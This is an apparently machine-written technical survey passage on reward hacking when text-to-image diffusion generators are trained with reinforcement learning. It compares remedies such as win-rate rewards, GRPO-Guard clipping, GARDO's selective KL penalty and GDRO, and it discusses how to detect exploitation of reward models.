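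Reference quality mattered mainly when it was poor. Seedream 3.0 scored 83.6 with the best two of 16 images as references and 80.6 with the worst two. It scored 82.7 with two unselected images, so generating and ranking 16 images for each prompt added less than a point.

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained RewardDance-style reward models on their own data. The nine-billion-parameter model ordered 78.2% of image pairs as people did, compared with 74.6% after ordinary training on human scores. The 27-billion-parameter model reached 84.3%, which supports using larger reward models. But the smaller model's scores tracked human scores slightly less well than after ordinary training. Jin and colleagues object that pairwise rewards lose fine differences in quality. They instead used scores for single images to train a generator in the ReFL style, and people preferred its images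 to the original generator's by a net 41.3%. This kind of training can therefore produce good results without a reference image.

### What RewardDance's variance measures

Wu, Gao and colleagues report that rewards from large reward models still varied widely late in training, while rewards from models with one or two billion parameters settled into a narrow range. They conclude that high variance is a sign that the generator is still exploring, "proving their resistance to hacking", and that low variance means it has collapsed into producing uniform images with high rewards.

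They calculated the variance over a sliding window of 1,000 training steps. Such a window covers many prompts and a generator that keeps changing, so its variance has two parts:

variance in the window = average variance within a prompt + variance of the prompts' averages.

The averages differ because some prompts are harder and because the generator improves during the window. GRPO removes these differences by subtracting each group's mean.

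Two hypothetical cases show how much the quantities can differ. In the first, every image gets a reward of 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. The standard deviation in the window is 0.4, but GRPO would have no signal because all images of the same prompt have the same reward. In the second, each prompt's images are split evenly between rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. The standard deviation in the window is only 0.1, but GRPO could learn from every prompt.

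A wide spread of rewards does not guarantee varied images either. Suppose a judge's log-odds for two images are −0.5 and +0.5, and a more confident judge doubles both. The standard deviation of the "yes" probabilities rises from 0.12 to 0.23, although the images are the same. Larger models may simply be more confident. Conversely, a generator that wins nearly every comparison has rewards close to 1, so their variance is small even if its images are diverse.

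Wu, Gao and colleagues also found that the reward had more variance when it was a "yes" probability than when it was an ordinary score from a reward model of the same size. A probability and an unbounded score have different units, so their variances are comparable only on a common scale. Razin and colleagues rescaled their reward models for this reason.

### Is variance the cause?

No experiment in *RewardDance* changes the reward variance while keeping the reward model the same. Larger reward models had higher variance, but they were also more accurate on outside data, and Seedream 3.0's scores rose in the same order as both. The greater accuracy would explain the improvement even if the higher variance had no effect.

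Wu, Gao and colleagues found similar evidence without training the generator, by using their reward models to choose among several partly finished images during generation. Seedream 3.0's score rose from 74.1 to 75.1 with the smallest reward model and to 80.5 with the largest. Sustained exploration during training cannot explain this gain.

The log-sigmoid experiments show the opposite pattern. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from the original. Those trained on transformed rewards had a narrower spread of reward-model scores than those trained on untransformed rewards, with fewer very low and very high scores. They also used fewer shortcuts to exploit the reward.

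For ReFL-style training, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) proposes a different warning sign, sharpness, which measures how far the reward falls when an image changes slightly in the worst direction. When Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with a related method, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so these two reward models tended to rate the images lower when the HPSv2 reward was more sensitive to tiny changes. This too is only a correlation, but sharpness describes a weakness that gradient-based training can exploit directly.

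Experiments by Razin and colleagues and in *ExploreNet* showed that within-prompt variance affects the speed of learning, but neither result concerns resistance to reward hacking. To test whether variance provides that resistance, researchers could train several generators with the same RewardDance judge at different temperatures. This would change the variance of the rewards but not which image the judge prefers. They would have to adjust the learning rate to keep the updates the same size, then ask people whether the high-variance runs produced better and more varied images.

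## Do these changes stop the generator from exploiting the reward model?

Neither win rates nor reward scaling stops a generator from exploiting its reward model. They can reduce the influence of some random errors and slow the damage, but they don't change how the scores rank a prompt's images, so an image wrongly ranked first stays first. Only a judge with different errors, or an additional check, changes that order. Other researchers attribute the exploitation to clipping or the KL penalty. Their remedies preserve image quality better at the same reward, but they don't correct the reward model either.

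### A small bias in every comparison

Suppose a reward model makes random errors with a standard deviation of t and also adds a quarter of t to the score of every dark image. Take a dark image and a bright one of equal quality. The difference between their two random errors has a standard deviation of √2 × t, so the dark image wins with probability

Φ(0.25 / √2) = Φ(0.177) ≈ 57%,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

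Win rates barely weaken this bias. In a group of four dark and four bright images of equal quality, sorting the scores gives the dark images an average win rate of 0.54 and the bright ones 0.46. After group normalisation, the dark images' average advantage is about 0.25 higher than the bright images', compared with about 0.26 higher with the plain scores.

Such a bias accumulates over many updates, while random errors largely cancel. If each of 400 updates raises the odds of a dark image by 1%, the share of dark images goes from 50% to 98%. If the direction of each change were random, the share would typically end up between 45% and 55%. Win rates also don't limit the drift, because the darkest images still win most often even once all the images are dark.

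Removing random errors can make the exploitation worse. If a better procedure halves t but leaves the bonus for darkness unchanged, the dark image wins 64% of the time instead of 57%.

Win rates help more when a flaw in the reward model gives a few images scores that are far too high, because win rates limit the advantage of outliers. The generator still learns to exploit the flaw, but more slowly.

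### What rescaling can do

Batch normalisation, super-linear shaping and the sigmoid all turn higher scores into higher rewards, so none of them changes which image ranks first for a prompt. But they can change how much each prompt counts, which affects how far the generator drifts for a given improvement in quality.

In the earlier example of signal and noise, true quality had a standard deviation of 0.010 in the wide group and 0.001 in the narrow one, with random errors of 0.003 in both. Suppose the reward model also adds 0.00075 to the scores of dark images, though darkness has nothing to do with quality. With group normalisation, the push towards dark images is 3.3 times as strong in the narrow group as in the wide one, although the narrow group has almost no quality to gain. Batch normalisation makes the push equally strong in both, and the generator drifts about half as far towards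 darkness for the same gain in quality as it does with group normalisation.

This helps, but the drift continues. In their survey of GRPO for generators, Liu and colleagues describe amplifying tiny score gaps as a cause of unstable updates. Fixing that instability does not necessarily correct bias.

### What a judge would have to get right

A win-rate reward would prevent the drift towards darkness only if the judge chose the darker of two otherwise equal images half of the time, and kept doing so as the images got darker. The same would have to hold for saturation, sharpness and every other feature that the generator can vary. Otherwise, the drift stops only when an image with more of the feature loses as many comparisons as it wins. High accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee this, because most test pairs differ in more than one feature and come from generators that weren't trained against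 the judge.

A pairwise judge is more likely to meet the condition, because it could detect that two images differ only in brightness and score them as a tie.

But comparisons within a group can't reveal drift shared by every image, because the images all come from the current generator. For this reason, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a comparison with the original generator. The paper is by Ban, Hsu and colleagues at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on votes between images from unnamed generators. They found that a generator had drifted towards photorealism even when a prompt asked for a storybook illustration. Since a single image may not show whether it is too photorealistic, their detector compares it with the original generator's image for the same prompt, in both orders. A separate detector looks for garbled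 text.

If either detector finds a fault, the program removes any positive preference reward:

new reward = z − v × max(z, 0),

where z is the normalised preference score and v is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. Unlike a rescaling, this can move the top-ranked image down.

These vetoes had little effect on overall quality. In comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev, judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the generator won 63.5% with them and 64.2% without them. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the vetoes, up from 3% without them. When Ban and colleagues instead gave the generator a bonus for passing the detectors, its win rate was only 52.6%. They designed the veto to avoid giving the generator another score to exploit, as a bonus does.

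A larger reward model trained on more data did not stop the exploitation either. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model with 27 billion parameters on about five million votes. When they used it as the only reward for training FLUX.2-dev, the best of five saved versions won just 50.7% of comparisons with the original model, and the images became steadily less faithful to their prompts as training went on. The result was 26.6% for Ideogram 4, another open generator, where every run also included a reward for rendering text. They already divided advantages by a batch-wide standard deviation, so the exploitation did not depend on dividing by each group's standard deviation.

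*DiT-Reward* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward model built on an image generator instead of a vision-language model. In training with Flow-GRPO, both kinds of reward model led to visible reward hacking around step 1,020. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, and the images accumulated invented details.

### Artifacts under every reward

The most systematic study of what generators exploit is by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator that produces an image piece by piece, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

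- HPS, the human preference score
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- the combination of HPS and Grounding DINO

Each reward mostly improved the measures that resemble it. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects, and the quality measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the object scores but lowered the aesthetic score. PickScore and UnifiedReward, which none of the runs optimised, did not rise consistently under any reward.

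Training with HPS produced vivid, over-saturated images, while training with either of the other two single rewards produced plain scenes with one object in the middle. But distorted structure appeared under all four rewards, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues judged the saturation and distortions by looking at the images.

To find out why the rewards didn't prevent such errors, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts for the same prompt.

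| Reward model | Clean image scores higher | Tie | Image with artifacts scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did barely better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs, so it usually provided no signal against artifacts. The aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image in 58% of pairs, about as often as the dark image wins in the example above. Win rates computed from any of these scores would also fail to penalize artifacts reliably.

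Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier, and both scores rose moderately. The images still looked over-saturated and had artifacts, so Hong and colleagues call the benefit partial. The table would lead one to expect this, because adding two rewards can offset their separate biases but can't correct an error that neither detects.

Their own remedy, ArtifactReward, rewards the missing property, the absence of unrealistic artifacts. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, whether an image contains such artifacts, and used the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question until the answers best separated about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward then chose correctly in 80% of the test pairs, though this figure may be too high because the tuning images were of the same kind as the test images.

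The next table shows results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, with GPT-4o as the judge. The two versions of Janus-Pro have one billion and seven billion parameters.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Match with the prompt, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.416 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.478 |
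| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.426 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.647 | 0.478 |

Training on HPS alone made the larger model's images less realistic, but adding Grounding DINO made them more realistic than they were before training. Training the smaller model on HPS improved realism despite the artifacts. A generator can exploit the reward model and still improve in the same run, and a weak generator has more room to improve before the errors dominate.

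ArtifactReward increased realism in every setting. The aesthetic scores usually fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. But ArtifactReward is itself a learned reward model that is wrong on a fifth of the test pairs, and the generator might learn to exploit those errors too if trained for longer.

### Is the clipping at fault?

*GRPO-Guard* blames a failure of the clipping, which acts on the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. For a single number with Gaussian noise, the logarithm of this ratio is

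log ratio = −Δ² / (2s²) − Δε / s,

where Δ is the distance between the old and new centres of the bell curve, s is its width and ε is the noise drawn during sampling. The last term averages zero, but the term before it is never positive, so the log ratio is negative on average. Steps that led to good images therefore rarely reach the upper limit, and the update keeps reinforcing them. Steps that led to bad images reach the lower limit more easily.

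The width s also differs between denoising steps, so one clipping range can't suit all of them. In a Flow-GRPO run, no ratio exceeded the upper limit, but many fell below the lower limit at the last step.

As a remedy, the program first adds Δ²/(2s²) to the log ratio and multiplies the result by s. This leaves −Δε, which is centred on zero and no longer depends on the width s. The program then reweights the denoising steps, which reduced the variation in gradient size between them from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold.

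The next table compares runs with and without GRPO-Guard after the same number of steps. "Outside quality" is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, relative to the generator before training.

| Generator and training reward | Training reward, without → with | Outside quality, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
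| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX, text | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

The training rewards are almost equal in each row, so GRPO-Guard didn't preserve quality simply by learning less. It prevented all of the decline in outside quality on FLUX, but less than a third of it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval. People also preferred its images when they compared 100 pairs for each of the GenEval and text tasks.

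The experiments support the claim that the clipping failed and that repairing it helps, but they don't show that this failure is the root cause of reward hacking. The average log ratio is never positive for language models either, because it equals minus a KL divergence. The explanation therefore depends on how large the skew is compared with the clipping range, which is only 0.0001 in the Flow-GRPO runs. More importantly, generators also exploit their rewards under DiffusionNFT, which doesn't use probability ratios. In a *GARDO* experiment, DiffusionNFT raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.94 while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 5.66.

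Clipping limits how far an update moves the generator in the direction set by the reward model. According to *GRPO-Guard*, its method can't eliminate hacking that comes from the reward model's limitations.

### Penalising only the doubtful images

*GARDO* argues that a KL penalty is necessary only for images whose reward is wrong, because penalizing all images also holds back learning from correct rewards.

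To find suspicious images, the method compares the training reward with two other reward models, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. It converts each score into a win rate within the batch, because the raw scales differ, and calculates

uncertainty = win rate under the training reward − average win rate under the other two.

The program uses win rates here to detect exploitation, not as the reward. An image that beats 95% of the others on the training reward but only 40% and 30% on the other two rewards has an uncertainty of 0.60. If it beats 90% and 80% on those two, its uncertainty is 0.10. The program applies the KL penalty to the images with the highest uncertainty, initially the top 10%.

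GARDO makes two more changes. It replaces the reference copy in the KL penalty with the current generator whenever the two drift too far apart, and at least once every 100 gradient steps. It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the image-recognition model DINOv3, so good images that differ from the rest count for more.

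Here are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward.

| Training method | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Same as previous row, with a KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
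| GARDO without the diversity change | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss of quality, though the HPSv3 score still ended below its starting value. The universal penalty fully protected quality but slowed learning. These runs don't show how much of GARDO's benefit comes from choosing which images to penalise and how much from renewing the reference.

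The third row directly tests whether amplified score gaps cause reward hacking. Removing the division by the standard deviation recovered only 6% of the loss in HPSv3 and 29% of that in PickScore. When the reward was text accuracy, it recovered 13% and 40%. Amplification therefore seems to contribute to reward hacking but not to be the main cause. However, both tasks use rule-based rewards, whose standard deviations vary less between prompts than those of preference scores, so the division may do more harm when the reward is HPSv2 or PickScore.

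GARDO's check for suspicious images can also miss a bias that the reward models share. If all three give higher scores to saturated colours, their scores for a saturated image agree, and the program doesn't penalise it. Renewing the reference is also risky, because each new reference includes earlier drift.

### A comparison that is still missing

These methods change different parts of training, so a single training run could combine them. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes how Pref-GRPO's win rates are used directly in standard GRPO, which leaves the clipping and the KL penalty unchanged. GRPO-Guard changes the clipping, and GARDO changes the penalty.

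No published experiment seems to have tested such a combination or compared the methods directly. *GARDO* criticises Pref-GRPO for needing a lot of compute and working only with preference rewards, but does not test it. Sun and colleagues discuss Pref-GRPO, GRPO-Guard and GARDO, but their main experiments compare super-linear shaping only with DanceGRPO. *GRPO-Guard* uses Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO as its baselines.

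A useful experiment would train the same generator on the same preference score, switching win rates, the repaired clipping and the selective penalty on or off in every combination. Researchers would then compare image quality at equal values of the original score. If win rates help only by making updates smaller or steadier, their benefit should shrink once the clipping works.

### Is slower exploitation good enough?

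A method that only slows exploitation may still be useful, because developers can stop training before the images get worse. Its value depends on how much the images improve before that point. If the method slows learning and exploitation equally, a lower learning rate would have the same effect.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, object to KL penalties because images from runs with and without a penalty showed similar kinds of hacking at similar rewards. Adding a preference reward to GenEval helped more, restoring missing backgrounds and delaying the hacking. The hacking returned with long enough training, so they still recommend stopping early.

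The observation about KL penalties is based on looking at images, and it conflicts with the experiments in *Flow-GRPO*, where a suitable penalty preserved image quality at the same reward. GRPO-Guard and GARDO also preserved more quality at nearly equal rewards, so some methods do more than slow training.

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the generator on a fixed set of images made by the original FLUX, so it never gets rewards for images made after it has begun to drift. They compared this method with Flow-GRPO on text rendering and asked people to pick the best image for each prompt.

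| Generator | Text score | Best match with the prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | – | 27% | 33% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33% | 34% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 17% | 18% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained further | 0.95 | 10% | 8% |

At the same text score, people chose GDRO's images about twice as often as Flow-GRPO's. Further training raised Flow-GRPO's text score, but people chose its images less often. When people judged only the accuracy of the text, they saw no winner among the trained generators in 83% of cases. The text-reading software had trouble with slanted lettering that people could read, so part of the higher score came from making text large and easy for the software to read.

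Early stopping can't help if training on a reward lowers image quality from the start. When Ban and colleagues trained on PickScore alone, Gemini rated the generator below the original at the first checkpoint they evaluated and at every later one. Early stopping also requires a sign that quality has begun to fall. The training reward doesn't provide one if it keeps rising, or if it is a win rate whose average is always one half.

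### Measuring exploitation without a reward curve

The easiest check is to score the images with a held-out reward model, one not used in training. Its main weakness is that it may share the training reward's biases. In the *GRPO-Guard* experiments, ordinary Flow-GRPO training on PickScore raised held-out quality scores by 16%, even though the images had near-identical faces and distorted bodies. Three held-out preference models did not detect these defects.

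Whether a held-out scorer detects reward hacking also depends on what it measures. Wang, Chen and colleagues used UnifiedReward to score a generator that had severely hacked its GenEval reward. The generator's score for matching the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45, while its style score fell from 3.24 to 3.09. They therefore propose a corrected score that combines the training reward with signs of hacking from UnifiedReward.

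Averages can hide exploitation too. Suppose half of the images gain three points on one scorer and lose one on another, and the other half do the reverse. Both averages rise by a point, although no image improved on both. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the images that beat the baseline on every scorer and those that lose on every scorer. Their best method beat the baseline on all four scorers for 17.1% of images. If the two generators were equally good and the scorers unrelated, this share would be 6.25% by chance, and it would be higher if the scorers tended to agree.

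A win rate against the original model can reveal drift that affects all the new images, but the result depends on the judge. The generator that Ban and colleagues trained only on their own preference model had a win rate of 50.7% with Gemini as the judge and 41.7% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The one trained only on PickScore had win rates of 46.1% and 51.7%, so the two judges disagreed about which generator was better. Using the same judge to choose the best checkpoint also inflates the result.

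**Colour saturation** is easy to calculate and doesn't rely on a learned judge. Chang and colleagues tracked it in their longer runs with Swap-Pair. But it detects only a failure that someone has already thought of, so it would miss bent rackets, oversized lettering and identical faces. A change in saturation also isn't always a fault, since a prompt for a neon sign calls for strong colours. Comparing each image with the original model's image for the same prompt helps to separate faults from colours that the prompt calls for.

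Researchers usually measure diversity by how far apart the images generated from one prompt are in a vision model's feature space. A sharp fall, such as from 21.8 to 15.6 in the GARDO experiment, is a clear warning. A rise is harder to interpret, because random artifacts also make images differ. GARDO's own score of 25.0 is not an independent test, because the method rewards distance in the same DINOv3 features that the score uses. Its tests with ImageReward and the aesthetic score have a similar problem, because GARDO also uses both in deciding which images to penalise.

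**Human judgement.** People can notice faults that no one thought to measure, and their preferences are what the reward is supposed to represent. Ban and colleagues' best version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on the Arena leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Such votes are slow and expensive to collect, and raters often disagree. The reward model was also trained on votes from the same website, so the result is weaker evidence about people with other tastes. Raters who see one image from each generator also can't tell that a generator always draws the same face, because they would need to see several images of the same prompt side by side.
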